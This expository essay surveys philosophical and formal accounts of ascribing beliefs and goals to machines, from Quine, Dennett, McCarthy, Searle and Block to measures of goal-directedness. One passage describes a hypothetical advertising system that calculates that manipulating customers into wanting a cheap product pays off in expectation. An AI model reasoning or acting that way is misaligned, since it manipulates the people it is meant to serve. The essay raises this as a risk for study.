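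New options therefore rule out the bare list and favour short descriptions that cover many cases. But the reverse of her new theory, that he wants something cold on cold days and takes whatever he wants least, predicts the stew equally well. She can still divide a policy that covers the stew into a planner and a reward in all the old ways. Observation and simplicity help her predict what he will do next, but they don't help her work out what he wants.

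### Translation and charity

The same problem arises in translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. A speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit too, since one is never present without the other. If she asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one, she has to translate "the same" first, and she can adjust that translation so that the speaker's answer fits either reading of "gavagai".

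Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate. According to *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, this means that linguists could write rival translation manuals that fit all the facts but disagree radically about what sentences mean. Each manual works on its own, but a mixture of two generally doesn't. The same work argues that nobody has yet formulated the thesis adequately. In *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, Nimtz (2005) gives a version that he thinks both Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to establish, which is that every language has indefinitely many fundamentally different but equally correct interpretations. On Kupffer's reading, however, Quine's argument suggests that translation from scratch may settle the meaning of some sentences but not of others.

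Davidson extended the problem to belief. What a speaker will say depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, so an interpreter who changes his account of one can compensate by changing his account of the other. In Davidson's example, a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he had a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently.

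Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*, under which an interpreter should prefer readings that make the speaker mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Dennett's rule of ascribing the beliefs a system ought to have has much the same effect. Charity rules out readings such as the perverse thermostat, or a man who always eats what he wants least.

Unlimited charity, though, leads to the fully rational reading, in which the man really did prefer salad when the soup was behind the pillar. The interpreter has to decide how much error to allow, and Stich's examples of bad reasoning show that the amount is often more than a little.

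Charity doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Davidson thought the remaining choices were as harmless as choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy thesis means that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Dennett also accepted that two ascriptions might fit equally well, with no further fact to make one of them right, but he agreed with McCarthy that such cases would be rare. He made a small crossword with two complete solutions to illustrate how hard it would be to do the same with a large one.

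Whether a system with two equally good interpretations has real beliefs at all belongs to the dispute over realism.

### What can separate the rivals

McCarthy's point about our acquaintances now looks less convincing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people mostly agree about what others want, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what someone is likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. If everyone shares them, the ambiguity remains but nobody notices it.

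The agreement is also incomplete. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

A single assumption, such as that people seldom choose what they least want, rules out the mirror-image reading. Ruling out every contrived reading would take more assumptions, because someone can construct a new one by treating the man as fully rational on Mondays and indifferent for the rest of the week. For a machine, the designer's purpose provides much of the missing information.

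An observer can also look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both call in the hand described above, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants money. This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, so someone would have to check that a function called "card estimate" responds to cards, and a human brain has no such labels.

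If two ascriptions predict the same action in every situation, anyone who only wants to know what the system will do can use whichever is easier. The choice matters to someone who wants to change the system. If a surgeon cured the man in the canteen of all his errors, for example, the man would eat soup on every cold day according to the intended reading, but salad according to its mirror image.

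The choice between these readings also matters to anyone who wants to help. On the intended reading, the manager should move the soup out from behind the pillar. On the fully rational and indifferent readings she needn't bother, and on the mirror-image reading she should hide the soup every cold day. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that if a helper has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever she does, there is one under which she does at least half as badly as anyone could.

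They also describe a helper that can influence the person it helps. An advertising system may show people manipulative adverts and conclude from the sales that they really like the product. On one reading, the customers now want it. On another, they want what they always did, and the adverts have overridden their choices. Both readings fit every purchase, and a system that tries to satisfy people's wants may have a reason to gamble on the first reading. Suppose that serving a customer's original wants is worth 10. Getting her hooked on something cheap would be worth 500 if she then truly wanted it, and 5 if she didn't. Even if the system gives the first reading a probability of only 2%, the expected value of hooking her is 0.02 × 500 + 0.98 × 5 = 14.9, which is more than 10.

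## Measuring when a mental-level description beats a lower-level one

Before choosing between rival mental descriptions of a system, an observer can ask whether any such description is useful. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, argued that describing a light switch this way is coherent but gains us nothing, because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description. In the mental description, the switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current exactly when it believes we want it to, and we flick it to tell it what we want. Shoham noted that explanations in terms of minds tend to disappear as people learn more. For example, children of about four to six may claim that clouds move because they follow us around, but they stop claiming this when they are older.

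People can be tempted to describe a system in mental terms even when they understand its mechanism. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into snakes. A snake with a plastic bead for a head swam around picking up loose spheres, and grew longer and faster as it did so. A journalist wrote that it "acts hungry". The physics is fully understood, and beim Graben concludes that even an observer who knows it can take the intentional stance. But the stance adds something only if "it is hunting" helps her predict which way the snake will turn. If she could predict this just as well from "it wanders about and collects whatever it touches", attributing hunger to the snake adds nothing, just as attributing beliefs to a light switch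 adds nothing.

Shoham set three conditions for saying that part of a machine is a belief. There must be a precise theory of belief that roughly matches ordinary use, the part must obey the theory, and the theory must be useful for analysing or designing the machine. His best example was a network of processors that send one another messages. Engineers already reasoned that processor B wouldn't send its next message because B knew that processor A didn't yet know the network was back up. The formal theory defines knowledge as Brafman and Tennenholtz did for their robot, with the possible states of the whole network as the possible worlds. Engineers could have replaced "knows" with statements about those states, but the statements would have been too complex to follow.

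The theory therefore makes the processors logically omniscient, like Newell's agents. Shoham thought this assumption was harmless for these networks, where the reasoning was simple, but useless for cryptography, where security depends on nobody having time to work out all the consequences of what they know. He left users of the theory to judge whether it is close enough for their purposes.

### Patterns in noisy dots

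In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett suggested something easier to measure. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which gave five black squares in a line. The program also added noise, from 1% in one frame to 50% in another, where nobody can see the squares.

Sending a frame of black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame takes far fewer if the sender describes it as "ten black, ten white, and so on" and lists the dots that are wrong. Noisier frames need longer lists, and in the noisiest frame the list takes as many bits as the pattern saved. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot description, even if nobody ever thinks of it.

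Dennett required the method to work for any frame, which rules out naming the frames A to F and sending only a letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so giving each one a name would again take 900 bits.

People often don't need an exact copy of the data. Two of Dennett's frames have different dots, but both fit the description "bar code with 25% noise". Printing an exact copy of one frame requires a record of every exception, but someone betting on the colour of each dot may be satisfied with winning three times out of four. Two observers can therefore rationally prefer different patterns in the same data if one minds mistakes more than the other. Martínez has since developed the link between patterns and compression, using the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another.

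### A cart that turns left or right

We can apply Dennett's test to behaviour. Suppose a warehouse cart reaches a junction 1,000 times and turns left or right each time. Two people know the cart's situation at each turn, such as its parcel's destination and which aisles are blocked, and one wants to tell the other which way it turned. Listing every turn takes 1,000 bits. Instead, the sender could use 60 bits to describe a goal, such as getting each parcel to its dock quickly, and then list the turns that don't fit that goal.

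If the goal is wrong about a fraction *e* of the turns, an efficient list of the errors takes about

1,000 × [−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)] bits.

| Turns the goal gets wrong | Goal | List of errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 60 bits | 141 bits | 201 bits |
| 20% | 60 bits | 722 bits | 782 bits |
| 40% | 60 bits | 971 bits | 1,031 bits |

At 40% error, the goal isn't worth mentioning, although knowing it would still help someone guess the cart's turns slightly better than chance. That small advantage would outweigh the 60 bits after about 2,100 turns.

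Suppose an engineer can describe the cart's controller exactly in 400 bits. This description is shorter than the goal description at 20% error but longer at 2%, and the two are equal at about 6.3%. At 20% error, the goal still counts as a real pattern by Dennett's test, because 782 bits is less than 1,000. A description can therefore pick out a real pattern and still be a poor choice because a shorter one is available.

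The result also depends on how long the observer watches. If she needs every turn to be right, she has to list the errors, and even at 2% error that list keeps growing. After about 2,400 turns, the exact mechanism is shorter than the goal plus the list. If she can accept 2% error, she doesn't need the list, and the goal takes only 60 bits however long she watches.

The same arithmetic can show whether an extra belief is worth ascribing. Suppose that at 2% error, 15 of the 20 wrong turns happen with parcels for dock 3, and all 15 make sense if the cart believes dock 3 is closed. Suppose also that this belief takes 30 bits to state. Adding it leaves five errors, which take about 45 bits to list, so the total falls from 201 bits to 135. A belief about Waterloo would add bits without removing any errors. The comparison therefore makes McCarthy's preference for ascribing no unnecessary beliefs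 measurable.

A contrived goal does badly too. We could say that the cart wants to do exactly what its controller makes it do, but then we would have to describe the controller, and the total would be 400 bits plus a few more for the wanting. The mechanism alone is shorter. (This doesn't help with the mirror-image readings from the previous section, which cost about the same as the originals.)

A description can also save bits without predicting exactly which action the system will take. Dennett remarked that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. If it rules them out correctly, and the remaining moves are equally likely, it saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move.

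The weak point is the 60-bit figure for the goal, which is that low only because the person receiving it already knows how to find a quick route. An engineer who knew this type of controller might also need far fewer than 400 bits for the mechanism. Comparing description lengths gives a definite answer only once we have settled what both people know at the start.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to compare these two kinds of description. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule that gives its next output from what has happened so far, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal that it pursues, perhaps with mistakes. The same system can be described both ways, and they compare how probable each description makes its behaviour.

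The observer starts with a collection of device rules and a collection of goals, and gives each a prior probability. She works out how probable the system's actions would be under each rule and takes the average, weighted by the priors. Call this *D*. She does the same for the goals and calls the result *A*. If she started out thinking that agent and device were equally likely, then

P(agent | actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

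This is closely related to counting bits, because an ideal code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits for something with probability *p*. If the agent description is one bit shorter, the odds in its favour double.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules chose a move from the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, so even without mistakes there are about 280 trillion rules. There were only four goals, one for each balloon. Converted to bits, their results include:

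| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 93 | 44 |
| At random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The odds are over 200 million to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 900 to one that the triangle heading for the magenta balloon is an agent. The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would get the triangle there. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and describing it as a device was much more probable than describing it as an agent that wanted to avoid walls.

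For the fourth path, the result depends on the observer's assumptions. The agent description takes 44 bits if the triangle may change its goal on the way. If the triangle must keep a single goal throughout, the agent description takes 133 bits, and the device description is shorter.

The random path shows a different problem: Bayes' rule can give a bad description a high probability when the only alternative is worse. The method gives a probability of 92% that the triangle is a device, but neither description improves on a raw list of the moves. With four possible moves, that list takes two bits per step, or 200 bits in all.

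The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The planner for each goal used the triangle's position and a map of the grid, but the device rules couldn't use the triangle's position. The list of rules didn't include one like "go up to the third row, then turn right", although it would describe some purposeful-looking paths quite briefly.

To avoid choosing the list by hand, Orseau and colleagues considered using every rule that a computer could follow and giving shorter programs a higher prior. But any agent can be rewritten as a device by combining its goal with a program for planning, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of the planner. Taking computing time into account allows a bigger gap, but then almost anything may look like an agent, since the agent description isn't penalized for planning. They suggested counting the length of each goal twice to compensate,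 but they still call the final probability subjective.

One of their informal examples is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A description of its mechanism would be mostly a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. But to predict a move from that short description, an observer has to be able to find a good move herself.

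### If every system has a goal

McGregor and colleagues saw that this approach faces a difficulty because no kind of behaviour is unique to agents. They can find a contrived belief and goal to fit any system that doesn't act at random. Even a system that does act at random can have a trivial interpretation, such as one with a goal that nothing it does can affect.

The calculation by Orseau and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it also depends on each goal's prior probability, which can be tiny for a contrived goal. But the result then depends mostly on the priors.

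McGregor and colleagues suspect that telling useful ascriptions from contrived ones may depend on the limits on what a system can remember and work out. In one of their examples, a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He will leave too early if he always takes an exit and miss both if he never does. His best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. A driver with a memory would have no reason to do this, so the coin-tossing is evidence of both his goal and his limitation. But an observer can't ascribe to him beliefs that update by the rule McGregor and colleagues proved for agents without such limits.

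Their framework also ignores the form in which a system holds a belief. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without ever having thought that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The framework counts these as the same belief, so it can't predict which questions the person will answer more slowly or get wrong.

### Consistency instead of a contest

Biehl and Virgo don't compare predictions at all. The ball counter illustrated their test of whether a machine's states can stand for beliefs. They also test its actions. If ψ(*m*) is the belief ascribed to the machine in state *m*, and π* gives the best action for each belief, the machine's output ω(*m*) must satisfy

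ω(*m*) = π*(ψ(*m*))

Their worked example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above, and each input changes the number by a fixed formula. This description includes no beliefs or goals, but we can also read the number as the probability that a hidden switch is in the first of two positions. The formula is then exactly Bayes' rule, and 0.1188 is the point at which the best action changes, given a certain table of rewards. The machine never receives these rewards, which are only part of the interpretation.

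Biehl and Virgo built this machine from the known solution to a decision problem published in 1978. The example therefore proves that such machines exist, but doesn't show how to find an interpretation for a machine that someone else built. The test also doesn't determine which description to use. The machine passes even though its mechanism can be described in a few lines, and an observer needs to know the whole mechanism to run the test.

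### How much a goal helps

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a system can be predicted by assuming that it has a certain goal. In the paper's simplest example, cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time.

1. Choose a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each success rate the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour with that success rate. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. With a single decision, the result is the same formula as in inverse planning, with a different β for each success rate.
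3. Pick the version that best predicts the mouse. Here it is the one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compare its predictions with random guessing.

A prediction's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The best version scores −0.50 and random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum with two options.

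The first mouse scores about 0.28 bits, as does a cart whose goal fits 80% of its turns. Over 1,000 turns, that saves 278 bits. Describing the goal takes 60 bits, which leaves a saving of 218, the difference between 1,000 and 782. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is therefore the saving before subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal.

The score doesn't change if we double all the utilities, and it is zero if the system acts at random or can't affect the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse got its results by accident. They note that they could make the score negative for a mouse that does worse than chance, but they don't, for simplicity.

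If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can score each goal in a class and take the highest score. Both versions of the measure were tested in a small simulated world where an agent had to cross a grid to a goal square without being blown over a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as the agent acted at random more often. When goal squares were added to make the task easier, the score for the official goal fell, because an agent could more easily reach a bigger target by accident. The highest score in the class stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those.

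They also proved that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will seem at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal about next week in the agent's effects on tomorrow, but she may mistake an intermediate step for the goal.

The score depends heavily on what the observer measures. Any system that doesn't act at random gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so she has to leave the system's own actions out of the target. If she leaves out the system's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. She can't calculate the score from records alone, because she has to be able to try other behaviour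 in the same environment. In a large environment, the calculation may also take too long.

The environment also has to have some structure. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a test in worlds where each action led to random places. The best behaviours for 10,000 random goals were spread almost evenly over all possible behaviours, and even the most common one came up only one to three times. In such a world, pursuing a randomly chosen goal looks much like acting at random.

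MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not rule out treating Shoham's light switch as an agent. If the goal is for the current to match the position of the lever, a working switch gets a perfect score. Ascribing beliefs to the switch is pointless because we have a simple description of its mechanism, but the measure compares the goal only with random guessing, not with that description.

### Choosing a description in practice

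None of these tests covers everything a manager might want from a description of the warehouse cart. The number of errors she can tolerate depends on their consequences. An error rate of 20% may be fine, and the 60-bit goal enough, if she only wants to know roughly how busy the left aisle will be, but even 2% may be far too high if people walk across the junction.

She also has to be able to use the description in time. To predict a turn from the goal, she must work out the quickest route, but she may be able to look up the controller's rule in a table. For the policy network, the lower-level description is harder for most people to use. They could learn more by asking a good Go player than by studying the weights for years.

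The cart's goal and a table of rules for its turns might fit the old layout equally well, but only one of them will still work after someone moves the docks. If the cart plans its routes, the goal will still predict its turns, and the old table will be useless. If the cart only follows the table, it will keep making the old turns, and predictions based on the goal will be wrong. So the manager should move one dock and watch what the cart does before she relies on either description.

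If the manufacturer won't release the controller's program, she can't use the 400-bit mechanism. She can still compare goals with simple rules, as Orseau and colleagues did, by using a record of the cart's turns. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs suggest that the goal may also be useful when she has the program but doesn't know the cart's current state.

If she wants to change what the cart does, she needs a description that correctly predicts the effects of the change. The belief that dock 3 is closed explains 15 wrong turns, and she can easily test it by telling the cart that the dock is open. If the wrong turns stop, she has fixed the problem without reading the program. If they don't, then "it thinks dock 3 is closed" was only a short way of listing the errors, and someone will have to look at the controller.

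## Whether the ascribed beliefs are really in the system

Suppose the manager tells the warehouse cart that dock 3 is open, and the wrong turns stop. She now has good reason to say that the cart used to believe the dock was closed. Philosophers disagree about what would make that statement true. Some think it is enough that the belief sums up a real pattern in the cart's turns. Others think some part of the controller must have represented the dock as closed and caused the cart to turn away.

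### Levels in nature or in the eye of the beholder

Newell thought that whether a computer has a knowledge level doesn't depend on who is looking at it. One reason he gave was that most circuits have no logic-level description, so finding one is a discovery. Another was that people can build a machine to a symbol-level specification by routine methods, but nobody can add a new level between two existing ones just by thinking it up. "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist," he wrote. He therefore proposed the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that might be "dead wrong", and faulted Dennett for making levels depend on the observer. He also found no technical analysis of intentions in Dennett's papers, and no details of how lower-level mechanisms produce them.

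Both of Newell's arguments are weaker for the knowledge level than for the levels below it. Some systems lack those lower levels (an amplifier has no bits, for example), but McGregor and colleagues could fit some contrived belief and goal to any system that doesn't act at random. Unless Newell can rule out such contrivances, having a knowledge level is more like having mass, which every physical object has. Also, by his own account, nobody yet had a technology for building rational agents. Programming in Lisp automatically produced a system that processed symbols, but no language guaranteed a system that pursued goals rationally. Newell thought he could see roughly how this might be done, but admitted that the idea was speculative.

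Newell's criticism of Dennett fits the papers Newell had read better than it fits the later ones. In 1981 Dennett said that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact, and in "Real Patterns" he called his position mild realism. He placed it between Fodor's "industrial strength Realism" and the philosopher Richard Rorty's view that the patterns are only in the eyes of the beholders. Newell had accused Dennett of believing more or less what Rorty did.

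Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a chair's centre of gravity by taking it apart, and a ring's lies in the empty space in the middle, but people can use a centre of gravity to predict when something will topple. Dennett contrasted it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless for prediction. He thought beliefs were real in the way centres of gravity are, because describing a system by its beliefs is much more efficient than listing the details of what it does. When two sets of beliefs fit the same behaviour equally well, he therefore counted both patterns as real.

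### Fodor's inner causes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that having a belief takes more than fitting a pattern. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he held that a belief must have content and cause things, and that most of what people commonly assume about beliefs must be true of it. On his theory, someone who believes that it will rain has an inner representation, rather like a sentence in a language of thought, that means it will rain. This representation interacts with others, such as the one underlying her desire to stay dry, and together they cause her to take an umbrella.

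A woman leaves a party at half past ten, believing both that the last bus goes at eleven and that her former boss has just arrived. Either belief would give her a good reason to go. According to Fodor, there is a fact about which belief made her leave, and it depends on which representation caused her decision. A mild realist can look at what she does on other evenings, when she has a car or her boss is away. But if she would have left for either reason alone, those evenings may not settle which belief made her leave this time.

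Dennett's best counterexample to Fodor came from a chess programmer, who said a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit came from the way the program's processes worked together.

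Fodor replied that the rules by which a system thinks needn't be written down inside it, but the thoughts those rules operate on must be. He could therefore call the program's tendency to bring its queen out early a feature of how it thinks rather than something it believes. I find this reasonable, though an opponent who ascribes the belief can still predict the program's moves just as well. McCarthy, who thought that chess programs had almost no general beliefs about chess, would probably have agreed that the program didn't have this one.

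Newell was a realist about the knowledge level, but he denied that any physical structure in an agent *is* its knowledge, so he couldn't point to an inner item for each thing the agent knows. He also said that the knowledge level assumes that knowledge is about things and doesn't explain how it can be. To explain this, he looked to how symbols come to stand for things outside the machine, and to the mechanisms that make this possible. His account of what a system knows therefore needs something like Fodor's representations at the level below.

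### McCarthy's inside and outside questions

McCarthy thought people could agree on a great deal without settling any of this. In discussing free actions, he separated questions inside an approximate theory from the question of whether to accept the theory, and he suggested that the same division might help with other disputes. Whether the reservation machine refused a booking because it believed the flight was full is a question inside the theory, while whether to describe the machine by its beliefs at all is a question about the theory. He expected the inside questions to be technical, with definite answers that even people with opposite philosophies could accept.

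McCarthy named the philosopher Rudolf Carnap as the writer most sympathetic to his approach. Carnap had made a similar distinction in mathematics. Anyone who accepts the number system can show that there is a prime number greater than a hundred, but arithmetic can't show whether to accept the number system. Carnap treated the choice of a system as a practical decision, whereas McCarthy expected evidence to count for or against a theory. The evidence for a theory of skiing, for example, includes much more than one beginner's fall.

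McCarthy's definitions of mental qualities refer to the machine's internal state, so he was not a behaviourist, even though he ascribed beliefs to thermostats and cared so much about what ascriptions are good for. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that words like "intelligent" describe what people do and would do, not hidden causes of what they do. McCarthy presented his paper as partly an attempt to define mental qualities by the states of a machine, which Ryle had said nobody could or should do.

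He defended this with an example from physics. Suppose physicists define length by a procedure with a platinum bar. A few years later someone points out a flaw and proposes a better procedure, and the physicists accept it. If they had meant by "length" only what the old procedure measured, they would have rejected the new one because it measured something else. By the same argument, a behavioural test gives evidence of belief but doesn't define what belief is.

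McCarthy didn't go as far as Fodor, since he didn't require anything inside the machine to resemble the sentences it believes. On his view, a belief may depend on the machine's whole state, with no part of the machine dedicated to it.

### Searle and the thermostat

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no system has real beliefs just because it runs a certain program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules to match the symbols with others, and passes out answers so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He carries out a program without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either. He thought human thoughts have content because of the causal powers of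 the brain.

Searle used McCarthy's thermostat for a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that a theory is false because something absurd follows from it. He held that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies a thermostat has beliefs is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this rather than arguing for it, but he asked readers to think hard about what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have beliefs that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

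Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three beliefs, that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. Searle wrote that he admired McCarthy's courage.

In later work Searle separated real intentionality from what he called as-if intentionality. "I am thirsty" reports a real desire for water, while "My lawn is thirsty" only compares the lawn with something that has desires. Searle thinks that the thermostat, like the lawn, has only as-if intentionality, and that Dennett's stance can at most show that a system behaves *as if* it had beliefs.

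Searle took McCarthy to mean that most of the machines in a room have beliefs, including the telephone and the light switch. McCarthy denied this in a reply published in the same journal issue as Searle's article. His sentence was about machines that solve problems, and he doubted whether even a computer's hardware had beliefs apart from its program. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For instance, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace. This is a good explanation because the child already knows about being fooled. McCarthy compared the thermostat with the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to cope with no objects or one object, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

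McCarthy also had an answer to the Chinese room. Borrowing names from Robert Louis Stevenson, he called the man who follows the rules Hyde and the conversational process the man carries out Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll might, if the process met certain other conditions for understanding. Dennett argued similarly in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. He said that nobody claims the rule book gives the man new powers, because the powers belong to the whole system. Dennett added that he himself understands English, but his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that a person digests pizza but his stomach doesn't.

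Searle's list of what beliefs can be like is a weak objection to McCarthy, who ascribed mental qualities separately so that a machine could have a belief without being anxious about it. The candle also shows that the thermostat, unlike the lawn, acts on information about its surroundings that can be wrong.

Searle has a good answer to this, which is that people supply the standard by which the thermostat is wrong. The perverse thermostat was described as believing that cold rooms were too hot and wanting to make them hotter, yet it sent the same messages as an ordinary one. The only reason to reject that description was an expectation about what thermostats are for.

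In *True Believers*, Dennett discussed how this dependence might shrink. A simple thermostat has very little connection with heat. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could keep a tank full of water, and its supposed belief about the room would become one about the tank. Dennett then imagined giving it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear them say they were cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably cold in Winnipeg in December. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged, and makes it harder for an observer to say that its states are about something else. Dennett saw no point at which real beliefs begin. Searle would say that adding only more program and sensors never produces them.

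### Block's machine

Searle's argument would apply to any program. The philosopher Ned Block made a narrower argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which aimed to show that a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent being and still lack intelligence because of how it produced that behaviour. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

Block was arguing against an improved version of Alan Turing's test. In Turing's original, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and turning remarks into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left out the judge and considered the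 claim that intelligence is the *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

The usual objections to behaviourism don't refute this claim. The objections are that pain can't be the same as pain behaviour, because someone in pain can hide it and an actor can fake it. But a paralysed person who can't type still has the capacity to reply, and it is hard to see how someone with no intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly, for any length of time and on any subject.

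Block's machine does it from a list. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they might give those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works like this:

1. The tester types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence.
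3. It picks one of them at random and prints the second sentence.
4. The tester types another sentence, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three.

Block said that a machine that gets through an hour's conversation using replies its programmers typed in beforehand "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own chess ability from them.

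Block claimed only that some ways of producing behaviour are too simple to count as intelligent. He accepted that a machine could be intelligent. If people built one that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is when her parents have taught her well. He also accepted that intelligence could work differently from the way it does in humans. If we met Martians who wrote journals and made good films, it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent just because their brains processed information differently from ours.

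### What the size of the list implies

By Block's rough estimate, there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences. That gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ particles. If each particle could store a whole conversation, the list would be complete only for conversations of up to five sentences.

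Block also described a smaller version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the tester might say. If the tester makes fifty remarks, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Even if she had only ten remarks to choose from each time, it would have 10⁵⁰, about the number of atoms in the Earth.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He added that physicists hadn't ruled out infinitely divisible matter, in which a list of any length might fit inside a head. His reply seems right about the definition of intelligence, but the size of the list matters a lot to someone who meets a real machine and wants to know what is inside it. If the machine can keep up a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject the tester chooses, it can't be looking up whole conversations,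 so it must have a much more compact way of producing its replies. Its behaviour is then good evidence about its internals, even though it isn't the same thing as them.

Dennett made a similar point in a 1978 conference response to an earlier version of Block's paper. Newell and Herbert Simon had written that an intelligent system has to keep its searches from growing exponentially. In exponential growth, each extra step multiplies the work, as each extra sentence multiplies the length of Block's list. Dennett proposed to count a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly without such growth.

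Block replied that Dennett had now given up behaviourism, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also posed a dilemma about what the condition means. If a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, some cut-down version of Block's machine might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would break down on longer problems.

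Block also described a computer that predicts everything you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It solves the same equations again and again, so each extra hour takes no more computation than the last, and there is no combinatorial explosion. He believed this machine didn't think either, though he admitted that his argument was incomplete. I find this case much less convincing than the list, because whatever goes on in your brain when you think has a counterpart in the calculation. Anyone who accepts McCarthy's reply about Jekyll and Hyde could likewise say that the process the computer carries out might be thinking even if the equation-solver isn't.

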